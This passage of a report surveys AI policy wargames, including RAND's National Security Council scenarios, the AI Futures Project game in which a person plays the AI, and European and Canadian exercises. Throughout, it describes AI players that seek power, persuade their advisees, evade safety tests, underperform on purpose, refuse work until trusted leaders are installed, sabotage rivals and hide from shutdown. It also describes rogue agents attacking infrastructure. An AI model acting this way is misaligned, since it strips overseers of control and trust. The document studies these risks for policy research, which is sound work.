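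Players' choices among these options depended on what they believed about AGI. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or accelerate American progress, while those most worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an agreement. Players who expected AGI to give its first owner a decisive lead thought there was little time, and they considered measures that might destabilise relations with China more seriously. They also advocated a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues note the government could carry out only by "short-circuiting" its traditional processes.

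Despite their differences, the players emphasised that the government needed the expertise to understand advanced AI and a framework for collaborating with AI companies as the technology became more powerful.

### What this advice would do to control over AGI

Predd and colleagues were studying national security and do not report who would have ended up in charge of the company's system. The recommended measures would still affect control, each in a different way.

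Looser energy regulation would help every company that wants to build a data centre, whereas the government would choose who gets classified data, and competitors couldn't buy it elsewhere. If the data mainly benefited the company that had asked for help, the state would widen the lead of a firm already ahead. The system would also be harder for outsiders to scrutinise, since only people with security clearances could examine everything that had gone into it.

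Government support for an AI company doesn't by itself determine which of them makes the final decisions. In Intelligence Rising, companies in public-private partnerships often kept the decision about whether to deploy. The terms of the government's support would largely determine who controls the resulting system, but Two Moonshots leaves them out. Nobody plays the company, so the players can't negotiate what the government would get in return, such as a veto on deployment, a right to inspect the system or a share of the profits.

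The risk of theft is a serious argument for close government involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites an earlier RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. If a foreign government stole the weights, the company, the president and Congress would all lose exclusive control of them. The paper also notes that some in Washington want the government to do much more than protect weights. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

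An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes the opposite position. It argues that democracy depends on spreading power widely and that secret, centralised development of AGI would concentrate it. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government can guard a company's computers without deciding what the AI on them is for. The risk is that officials who come to provide security gradually take over other decisions, or that a company uses government protection to avoid scrutiny from anyone else.

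Short-circuiting affects who holds power inside the government. If officials skip congressional funding, competitive tendering or legal review, a handful of people could commit the state to one company and one system before anyone outside the meeting knew. Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups treats exclusive access to the best AI as a risk factor, and a decision like this could create such access even if nobody was plotting a coup.

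The technical expertise the players wanted would let officials test a company's claims. They would then depend less on its chief executive, who would otherwise be the only person able to tell them whether AGI had arrived. But if only the executive branch had people who could do this testing, Congress would have to rely on the president instead of the company.

Much of this depends on the belief that whoever builds AGI first will keep the advantage. The players could not check this belief, but how much haste they would accept depended on it. RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since argued, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, that an all-out race driven by this expectation would itself seriously endanger US national security. They propose a strategy inspired by the Cold War, in which a more resilient AI industry helps to deter conflict.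 The first mover may still have an advantage, but a government could set aside its ordinary checks because of this forecast and keep the new arrangements even after the forecast had turned out to be wrong.

An understanding with China would remove some of the reason to rush and make it less likely that one state dominates the rest. But like the guarantees between states that the designers of Intelligence Rising favour, it would not protect citizens from their own government.

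### Robot Insurgency: an attack with no known author

Robot Insurgency is about losing control of AI, but it also puts players in a position where they might claim emergency powers. Smith and colleagues wrote it to study both large AI-enabled cyberattacks and the possible loss of control over powerful AI, and chose to give more weight to loss of control because the harm could be so great. They published their report in October 2025, nine months before AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Washington think tank CSIS discusses that incident in *Red Kraken*.

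RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven at the senior level that RAND calls principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between runs. All 11 players in the fourth run came from government, whereas the third had one government staff member and nine junior analysts among its 12 players. These differences make any agreement among all four groups more interesting, but the groups were also responding to nearly the same briefing, since RAND made only small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs.

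The first turn opens after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack hit "cyber-physical systems", which are software-controlled machines and infrastructure, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power supplies. Other countries report similar attacks. The government cannot establish who is responsible. It is considering both military options against states that may be involved and a shutdown of digital systems to contain the damage.

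In every run, the players focused on identifying the attacker, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that would require the United States to respond forcefully and act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, the two countries would have to work together at once to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. Players thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

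Players therefore looked for steps that would be useful whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also feared further attacks, and said this uncertainty would make them favour more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

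When participants discussed a shutdown, they realized they didn't know which machines were most at risk, which infrastructure to unplug first or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown at all. Lacking anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also asked for estimates of the social and economic damage their emergency measures might do.

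### When the attacker turns out to be AI

In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. Nobody knows their goals, and the agents do not communicate.

Players' priorities changed because they no longer needed to choose between possible attackers. In all four runs they called for international cooperation, including with China, and wanted a back channel to Beijing that both governments had set up and were used to before any crisis. They also wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The agents had probably compromised much of the country's infrastructure beyond easy repair, so players in every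 run asked for backup systems they could reset it to.

Players still feared, as they had in the first turn, that hostile states would take advantage of the disorder, and they wanted ways to deter them. They therefore remained suspicious of China even as they sought its cooperation. One group pointed out that the agents had probably infiltrated the telephone and data networks too, which would hinder almost all of these plans. Officials would need a secure way to talk to companies and allies before they could coordinate anything.

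Two groups discussed what the public should do, and this produced the sharpest disagreement. Some players suggested something like wartime civil defence, in which civilians might destroy machines that could pose a threat. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to resolve the crisis and make the damage worse. Both groups agreed only that the government would need to communicate well, whatever it decided.

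Players also wanted to be able to capture and study copies of the rogue AI quickly, to trace its origin, understand its aims and find out whether its release had been an accident, but they were unsure who should do this work. Some thought the government should build the capability itself. Others favoured a rapid partnership with AI companies, because they have most of the talent. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI would require more AI, and they wanted a plan to keep research going during an attack. Following that advice would make the government depend more heavily on the leading companies while it was trying to bring AI under control.

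Many players said it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had already spread so far. The briefing specified how far the AI had spread, so their pessimism is a reaction to the scenario and not evidence of what a real AI system could do. It is better evidence that these players, including experienced officials, believed the United States had not planned for such an event.

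### Emergency powers over machines

No person or institution controls the decisive AI systems at the end of Robot Insurgency, so in that sense the scenario isn't about power concentration. It does list powers that people in government might want after such an attack, or to prepare for one.

The most important power is the ability to switch machines off. Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected systems selectively, and some suggested physical switches inside the machines, since software controls might be compromised too. Such switches would protect human agency by letting people overrule a machine that no longer obeyed them. But they would also give great power to whoever could operate them remotely. A government that could disable vehicles, robots and factory equipment to stop a rogue AI could also disable those of a protest movement, a newspaper or a regional government that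 had defied it.

The danger would depend on details the players did not settle. A switch that each machine's owner must operate by hand spreads control among millions of people but is slow in an emergency. A central switch is fast, but an attacker or would-be dictator would have good reason to seize it. Requiring two institutions to agree before anyone uses it would be safer, as long as they could still communicate during the attack.

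Players raised concerns about civil rights and security in two runs in which they also worked backwards from the crisis. Working backwards may have encouraged them to think about living with such switches in normal times, whereas people in the middle of an attack mostly want the switches to work. Two runs are too few to establish this, but RAND could easily test it by comparing groups that work backwards with groups that don't.

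Any central power of this kind would also have practical limits. Private companies make, sell and operate most of the machines, and many robots may come from abroad, so the government would need help from firms outside its jurisdiction. It would also rely on the owners of affected networks to report how the AI was behaving. Companies would therefore hold much of the ability to respond at the start of the crisis. The players' recommendations would move some of that ability to the executive branch, and the new partnerships would make certain companies more important to the state.

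The public has no comparable role. Players worried that people might panic, wanted to track their mood, and discussed how messages could guide them to be helpful. These are reasonable concerns for officials in the first week of an attack. But the players treated the public as a source of help or trouble, not as people who might be entitled to a say in whether the emergency measures continue.

### The same requests in a pandemic

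*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons.

Players again wanted the government to have more information and to understand it sooner. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also asked for ways to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities and more intelligence and counterintelligence. According to a summary by the aggregator site ThinkTankWeekly, they also consistently favoured public-private partnerships.

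The players' main policy dispute in this scenario was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and both options would affect who holds power. Restricting models would leave only a smaller number of companies and agencies with access to the most capable ones. Focusing on dangerous people would keep models more widely available but would require the state to watch more of its population, since it can't know in advance who will be dangerous. Players also recognised a tension between security and progress in science and commerce.

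In all three scenarios, players wanted the government to have its own ability to assess AI and its threats before the crisis. Their willingness to work with China varied more. Every Robot Insurgency group wanted to do so once a rogue AI was the common enemy, while players in Two Moonshots were divided because China was the competitor. Whether players wanted to share control or get ahead therefore depended a good deal on who the opponent was in the scenario.

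The recurrence is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be, because RAND asked about issues, capabilities and playbooks each time, the exercises share a format, and Gregory Smith co-wrote all three reports. In October 2025, Girven announced an upcoming report on Cyber Surprise, another of the nine scenarios, but did not describe its results.

### What the seating plan decides

The emphasis on the executive branch is partly realistic, because the Principals Committee does advise presidents in national security crises and RAND wants to know what its members would need. But the exercises do not show that the executive would dominate an AI crisis, because the designers gave it every role. Smith and colleagues mention that participants in some groups draw on their own knowledge and experience instead of playing council members. In the Robot Insurgency runs, however, nobody represented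 Congress, the courts, a state government, an AI company or the public.

Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks, but none concerns what Congress should authorise, whether a court could review a shutdown or when the emergency measures would end. The players might have raised these points if someone in the exercise had been responsible for them.

One week passes between the two turns of Robot Insurgency, which leaves a legislature little time to write a law, although a court can block a government order within days. The exercise also ends before many of the decisions that would have lasting effects on power, such as whether to renew an emergency order or dissolve a partnership that is no longer necessary.

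RAND also influenced the players by choosing which options they saw first. Listing military action and a digital shutdown prompts players to compare the two, and they may not think to ask for a third option, such as an emergency session of Congress. Players could still go beyond the list, and they raised their own ideas about back channels and civil defence.

Inviting legislators would not alone solve the problem. In July 2026 CSIS led a tabletop exercise with members of two US House committees. Defense One (2026) reported on a war game for lawmakers that month in which participants had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with private infrastructure operators, and whether moving US forces would deter China or make matters worse. These are largely decisions for the executive. To learn what a legislature might do about concentrated power, designers would have to let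 players use a legislature's powers, such as refusing money, demanding documents and limiting emergency authority.

Several of RAND's exercise authors care about these wider questions. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a way of living with it in which people keep "meaningful agency", and enough international stability to build that way of living. The National Security Council scenarios mostly examine international stability.

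Smith and colleagues plan to give future players some of the missing tools, such as rapid attribution of an attack, to see whether these help. They also want players to criticise playbooks that RAND has drafted, and say they need more runs before they can judge which policies are best. RAND could test institutional checks in the same way as tools without much difficulty. For example, half the groups could include a congressional leader who had to approve any shutdown lasting more than a week. RAND could then compare their advice with that of the other half to find out whether the check changed what officials recommended or only delayed their recommendations.

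## The AI Futures Project exercise, in which people play the AI systems

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise in which one participant plays the AI. Unlike the scripted rogue agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency, this player can bargain, give advice and keep secrets. The other participants must therefore decide how far to rely on the AI before they know its goals.

The AI Futures Project is an American non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is best known for AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 about how companies might automate AI research during 2027 and what would follow. More than 200 people, including experts and policymakers, have taken part in the exercise, according to a listing by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals.

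### A session from the AI's seat

*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* gives the US president, China and the chief executive of a leading AI company as examples of roles. Participants also describe people playing Europe, the AI safety community and the AI itself. A session lasts six hours or more, according to a participant who commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay about a similar game.

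In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the exercise with 11 other people, who drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Two of them played the president and his chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety field. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated. Each round took 30 minutes and stood for a few months, during which AI became more capable at the pace forecast in the scenario.

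Adler played the AI, and his first task was to roll dice for its values. He and the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful ones may or may not share human values. The roll gave him a character that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if it had to choose. In another session, the AI player drew goals from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. The other players may never learn the result during play. One group spent a session assuming that its AI was misaligned when it was aligned.

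Adler says his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be, so a human player is likely to understate what such a system could think of. The game can also overstate what an AI could achieve, because the players and the facilitator decide how well its efforts work. One person who took part in two sessions doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the games.

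### Deciding how much to delegate

In Intelligence Rising, a final die roll determines whether the AI is safe. In the AI Futures exercise, the dice roll comes earlier, and a person plays the AI according to the result for the rest of the game. Players in human roles can question the AI, test it and compare its promises with its actions, but some of their evidence comes from the person playing the AI, who may have reason to mislead them.

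The participant in two sessions concluded that, past a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance needs AI advisers, presumably because their rivals have them. A list of lessons from a tabletop game, quoted in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, also includes a point at which "I or we decide to trust the AIs".

Once everyone relies on such advice, the AI can gain a great deal of influence by persuasion, and the participant thought this could happen before its persuasive skill was superhuman. It could exploit any conflict among the humans. It could also influence the document in which its developer sets out how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The participant thought an AI that has the wrong goals but follows these rules and accepts correction could still become dangerous if the people it advises gradually rewrite the rules to suit it.

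This loss of human agency would not show on an organisation chart, because the same people sign the same documents and keep the formal power to reverse what they have done. But they rely on advice from the system they would be restraining when deciding whether to use that power. Neither a game in which a die stands in for the AI's character nor a briefing written in advance can produce this situation.

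### A pause proposed by Washington and one proposed by Beijing

The same participant played in two variants of the exercise, each with one government that is much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expect the real one to be. In "Plan A" this was the US government, which led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China" it was the Chinese government, which considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

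The participant attributed the difference to what each government could do if negotiations failed. In Plan A, the United States could go back to racing, probably win, and accept some risk that AI would take over. China was behind, so almost any deal that guaranteed it a share of the future was better than no deal. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, the United States had the same advantages in compute and international influence, but neither its government nor its leading company cared much about the risk of an AI takeover. Even if China was ahead on safety and put everything it had into closing the compute gap, it could still have nothing to offer that Washington wanted.

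Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. In a reply to the participant's account, an organiser agreed that China's position was difficult but wanted to run the exercise again with a team playing China that pushed for a deal from the start. The session had begun only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time for a slower approach.

It would take several more runs to tell whether the trouble lay in China's position or in how its player handled it. Someone would have to run the game with a bolder China from the same starting point, and then from an earlier one. If the AI player draws new goals each time, those goals may also explain part of the difference between two sessions.

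In both variants, the outcome depended on whether the US government wanted a pause. If that is realistic, very few people already have the ability, in practice, to stop AI development. But the finding depends on how much compute and influence the organisers gave each country at the start. "The humans won" means only that AI did not take over, and does not specify which humans would direct the systems built after the pause.

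The first variant resembles a policy that the organisers advocate. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", describes how decisive action by the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that this scenario simply assumes the government does what its authors recommend. The game makes much the same assumption by giving the players a cautious and competent president. The humans' victory is therefore some evidence that a pause could work if such a president wanted one, but not that a president would want one.

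In the same interview, Kokotajlo ranked concentration of power second among the problems he wants to solve, behind loss of control and ahead of a third world war. He called rapid AI self-improvement a power grab even if it goes perfectly, since a chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to make a puppet of the US government. He also said he may regret that almost nothing important happens in US domestic regulation in *AI 2040* until the agreement with China. He now thinks that serious domestic rules would probably come first and make the agreement easier to reach, an order that would give Congress much more to do.

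### Whose instructions the AI followed

The Optimal China session also included a power struggle inside a leading American AI company. One of the AI's goals was to follow its rules, for which the players used OpenAI's Model Spec. The AI player took this to mean that broad principles such as human rights came first and the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI system receives from its operator, came second. During the struggle, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the system prompt. Even if a court had recognised someone else as the company's rightful head, the AI would have kept obeying whoever wrote the prompt, at least within the limits of its principles.

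Those principles gave the public limited protection. The AI was strongly inclined to seek power, within some ethical constraints. The companies' safety tests missed this inclination because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would not have committed anyway.

Copies of the AI with different system prompts often came into conflict. In response, a reader of the participant's account objected that a game with only a few AI factions would exaggerate how concentrated power is. The reader expects most of an AI system's goals to come from its instructions, not from the underlying model. In that case, the future would contain thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals.

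An organiser replied that the game had thousands or millions of factions, but with very unequal amounts of compute. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same instructions and worked together towards the company's goals. They made up 20% of all AIs at the start and at one point a little more than half. The five largest factions controlled something like 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. The organiser therefore thought it reasonable, as a first approximation, to picture one to four important factions and many minor AIs that could cause trouble and give warnings but had no significant power.

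The percentages are rough figures for an invented world, but the reasoning behind them also applies to the real world. The number of AI systems with different goals is a poor measure of how widely power is spread unless one also knows how much compute each system has. Wider access did not change much in this session. For part of the game, the best model was not publicly available, and one AI with nearly half the world's compute was far ahead of the rest. The general public later had frontier AI, but the public's AIs barely affected the result. The reply to the reader suggested that they might have mattered more if there had been a pause, when the leading systems would presumably have stopped pulling ahead.

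Shares of compute could also change suddenly. At one point, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing hardware. A month of Taiwan's chip production was now larger relative to what remained, so control of the island became even more valuable.

### AIs that refused to work

In another session, all the AIs were misaligned. They declined to build more capable successors because they did not expect to be able to control them, the same problem that players in human roles had with the AIs.

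Readers disagreed about whether real systems would be so careful. One argued that AIs would face the same pressures as human developers. An AI might think that another company's system would go ahead if it refused, and its training would reward it for believing that its alignment methods were good enough. Another answered that people race partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and that more capable AIs would be less unsure and better at coordinating with one another, while human abilities stayed the same. A third thought the refusal made sense only if alignment is close to impossible, since a system slightly more intelligent than people might otherwise solve the problem and continue. At least one group of players, asked to reason from the AI's position, found a reason to stop that had nothing to do with human oversight, but the session cannot settle whether real systems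 would do the same.

AI players have refused for other reasons too. In one game, after the US administration had taken over an American AI company, the company's AI refused to continue capabilities research until the company put people the AI trusted in charge. It was still willing to sabotage the Chinese programme. Another account, from a player, describes a session in which a well-intentioned AI distrusted the company's leadership. The player thought the game was unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values.

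These refusals bear on Forethought's argument about coups, in which AI is dangerous because it replaces soldiers and officials who might disobey. An AI that refuses to work for leaders it distrusts restores that obstacle, but it also gains a say in who governs without being elected. Whether that protects human agency depends on the AI's values, which the human players cannot see. In the session where the Western AI was secretly aligned, it horrified the humans by openly announcing that it was underperforming whenever they tried to draw out its abilities. After the game, its player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition.

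Human players sometimes respond to a rogue system by switching everything off. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a session in Washington, D.C., with well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. The AI went rogue so obviously that nobody could miss the warning, and the players shut down AI across the world. The shutdown took a few months. By then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had switched off every other system that might have competed with it. In the end, most of the players agreed that they had lost.

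Nobody played out what happened next, so the defeat was the players' shared judgement about what a hidden superintelligence could eventually achieve. Other players who doubted that a system on a few computers could recover might have called the same position a victory. If the shared judgement was right, the governments in this session used their power to stop AI fully and together, but failed because they used it too late.

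### How the games fed into AI 2027

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They had no particular ending in mind at first, but after reaching a disastrous one, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the footnotes that this branch was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation.

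Power in the story becomes concentrated well before the two endings diverge. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, describes how the leading companies stop releasing their best systems, so most countries and parts of the US government know little about them until a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*. The story splits at a decision by a small Oversight Committee whose members include leaders of the AI company. In the hopeful branch, the committee restricts Agent-4, the company's most advanced AI, by locking the memory its copies share.

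At one stage, 250 people have inside knowledge of the project, 200 of them company researchers and 50 of them officials. Only 10 of the researchers work on alignment, and 15 of the officials come from the White House. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to intervene.

That is a defensible forecast, but the games cannot confirm it. None of the participants' accounts mentions a player for Congress or the courts. The scenario also sets the timetable for later sessions, which puts slow institutions at the same disadvantage as in Intelligence Rising. If a new group of players ends up with a handful of executives and officials in charge, the result may show something about AI or may only reflect the organisers' assumptions. The policy work also shares authors with the scenario. The *AI 2040 Plan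 A thread* names six authors of the newer scenario, and four of them, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, were among the five who wrote AI 2027.

A reader asked why, in the scenario's hopeful branch, Agent-4 does not notice that the committee has found it out and protect itself, given that it is in charge of the company's computer security. One of the scenario's authors gave several possible reasons, such as that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but mediocre at office politics, or that the committee might have decided out of its sight. He added that nothing like the reader's suggestions had happened in the wargames, though perhaps only because the players lacked imagination. He called the objection the best the team had received so far.

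He was right to add the qualification, because when people play an AI that is supposed to be smarter than they are, their failure to try something is poor evidence that the AI would not. The games are more useful to the scenario when play departs from it, because an unexpected refusal or a government's successful pause gives the authors a possibility they might not have written down otherwise.

### Improvised rulings and scattered stories

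The participant who said the session lasted six hours or more was frustrated by how the facilitator decided results. The participant wanted an accurate response to each of the players' creative strategies, but the facilitator, working alone, had time only for quick judgments. The participant had the same complaint about The Endgame, a similar game, and thought its hour and a half taught about as much as the longer exercise.

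*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes this difficulty in The Endgame, which D. Scott Phoenix designed for around 40 players. Factions could declare almost any action, with no explicit limit on their resources, and the game master ruled on the outcome. Three people played the AI, and there was some confusion about whether they represented a superintelligence or people abusing powerful "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards had been bypassed. Three more played the public. They complained for two rounds, then launched something like a coup against the US government, which the game never resolved. To resolve it, the game master would have had to improvise a ruling on whether the public could take power.

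The AI 2027 team has invited critics to join a game and write their own variants. A variant by people who do not share the team's views would be a better test than more sessions with the same assumptions. The team also wants an online version that as many as millions of people could play, with language models playing the other characters so that no one has to facilitate. This would at least make it possible to record many runs, although a model's rulings would need checking, as a person's do.

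For now, the evidence is anecdotal. The organisers do not appear to have published the rules or collected results, and readers have asked online for both. Some sessions are held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what happened but not who was there or who said what. Individual players have described perhaps seven sessions in detail, but about 25 had taken place before AI 2027 came out. People are more likely to write about a session that surprised or alarmed them than about one where little happened, so nobody outside the organisation can tell how often the AIs win, how often a government pauses in time, or how often one company ends up with most of the compute.

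## Exercises for those who do not control the leading AI systems

Most governments, businesses and campaign groups neither build the most capable AI nor have authority over the companies that do. These outsiders have little effect in most of the games described so far. The designers of Intelligence Rising found that such players seldom changed the outcome, and in one AI Futures session the public eventually had frontier AI but barely affected the result. Other organisers have given the main roles to European ministers, business and civil society leaders, or animal-welfare campaigners. These players' influence mostly lasted as long as someone more powerful needed their money, labour or access to their market.

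### European ministers and a company they had funded

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, held one exercise in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir and colleagues report that 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet in each session. The organisers used RAND's two-turn Day After method and took their account of the risks from the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

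In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded the model's developer as a national champion. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with open weights and few safety constraints. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its use is much harder to monitor or restrict.

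Officials spent some of their time debating whether they had a national crisis or a routine operational problem. They also had to decide what to do about FlowGPT's developer. Moving against the company would mean admitting that the government had failed to supervise it, and accepting the political and economic consequences of damaging a strategic asset. Officials could not assess the model themselves. The government had paid to support the company but still relied on it to report voluntarily how dangerous the model was, even though the company had an interest in playing the danger down.

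Proposals for protecting vulnerable systems ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical infrastructure. Officials also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

The open-weight model meant that no single company could decide who got the technology, but it also left the ministers without the one organisation they could summon, subsidise or threaten. A government that cannot build frontier AI may have more influence over one domestic company than over a model that everybody has, which gives it a reason to prefer concentration. The designers took away the ministers' influence between turns to see what officials would want next, so the loss did not result from any mistake by the ministers.

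Officials wanted governments to agree in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, to review how exposed their critical systems are, and to build their own technical capacity to evaluate AI. They found that giving specific, practical information to the people most at risk was more useful than broad warnings or silence. They also wanted international arrangements that could take effect quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow.

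Much of this resembles what RAND's American players asked for. Exercises in this format tend to produce such requests, and one of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, exists to do the kind of independent testing the officials said they lacked. The officials' last priority, which was more specific to their situation, was for developers to share information with government in a structured way, and they saw public funding and procurement as the means to obtain it. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario left open what a government should get in return for supporting an AI company. These officials had experienced a crisis in which the state had paid without securing the information it needed, which a clause in the funding contract could have required the company to provide.

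### When the developer is foreign

Making the developer a national champion gave the ministers an advantage that European governments often lack. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has limited leverage in the AI value chain, the series of suppliers from chips to finished applications.

Governments that do not control the leading AI systems may lack access to them in a crisis. The American company Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* describes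 how companies can cite the risk of EU regulation to justify restricting the EU's access, and how the US government can cite national security to keep it restricted.

Britain's exception suggests that expertise can partly make up for not having a leading developer. The government has backed the institute with £360 million, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year, and the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic's announcement. Developers benefit from tests that security experts trust. But Britain can't compel a foreign company to submit a model, so its access depends on the continued goodwill of the developer and the US government. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that alternatives must exist because the US government can restrict critical technologies on its own. It considers full technological independence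 unachievable for Europe and expects national security data to move gradually to home-grown systems while commercial users stay on American ones.

If FlowGPT had been foreign, the exercises would have tested different powers. The ministers could not have threatened to withdraw a subsidy, but they would have had no failure of their own to admit and might have found it easier to bar the model from their market. The exercises therefore posed a different problem from the one Europe would face with an American company, not simply an easier one. RAND could compare the two situations by making the developer domestic in some runs and foreign in others. Its *Infinite Potential* report on the European games covers 17 runs between October 2025 and February 2026, and a series of that size would be large enough to include both.

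### Canada and the assumption of omnipotence

Canadian officials considered a more extreme form of dependence. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes a one-day workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for 2030. The organisers chose these from 30 combinations of five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers. They chose mainly extreme combinations, because these are the most challenging and governments tend to neglect them.

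The options for a country like Canada vary greatly between the scenarios. If AI progress stalls, companies in most countries catch up and the government can concentrate on training, computing power and support for displaced workers. If AI comes close to AGI, countries fall behind if they adopt it too slowly and risk losing human control over decisions if they adopt it too extensively. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that any country could keep to a sensible middle course alone, since its competitors would face the same pressure.

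In the "Hyperpower" scenario, one company or government has the only superintelligence that people can control. The scenario assumes that whoever directs it has "effective omnipotence" over everyone else. Canada then has no useful move. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think humans are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence, but they include the case because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

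Their advice therefore covers the years before this scenario. If the leading AI powers are unwilling to cooperate, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest putting the most powerful AI under an international organisation whose members include rival military superpowers. They argue that even a well-established democracy might be unable to restrain a faction that controlled both the AI and the army, whereas rival states could threaten to retaliate if one of them tried to seize the AI.

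Unlike the guarantees between states in Intelligence Rising, this arrangement is also meant to protect citizens from their own government. But it would make Canada's safety depend on a balance between much stronger countries, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that a small international faction might take over the organisation.

### Business and civil society leaders

According to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026), a short description on a public discussion site, players in RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario take the roles of business and civil society leaders, rather than government officials, and face problems caused by AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts (2026) analyses this scenario together with another, Economic Crisis, and covers 26 runs of the two between April 2025 and May 2026. The participants were Americans, Europeans and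 Asians, and included people who had served in government, AI policy specialists, think tank researchers, and heads of companies and civil society groups. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control also covers 26 runs, of five scenarios including Business and Civil Society. Some runs may appear in both reports, so the two counts can't simply be added.

In nearly every run in the economic report, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining, unemployment benefits or job programmes could respond. If output grows while employment falls, income tax brings in less money just as more people need support. RAND recommends that countries coordinate their taxes on AI to stop capital from moving to wherever taxes are lowest. A country without a leading AI company needs this coordination more than most, because much of the profit it would like to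 tax may be earned abroad.

The report recommends trying out shorter working weeks, a universal basic income, national service and more paid care work as ways to share the gains. These would leave people with different amounts of influence. Under a basic income, the state would not depend on the people it paid, which is the weakness Kulveit and colleagues identified. Care work and national service would keep society dependent on people who could refuse to do them, at least until machines could do that work too.

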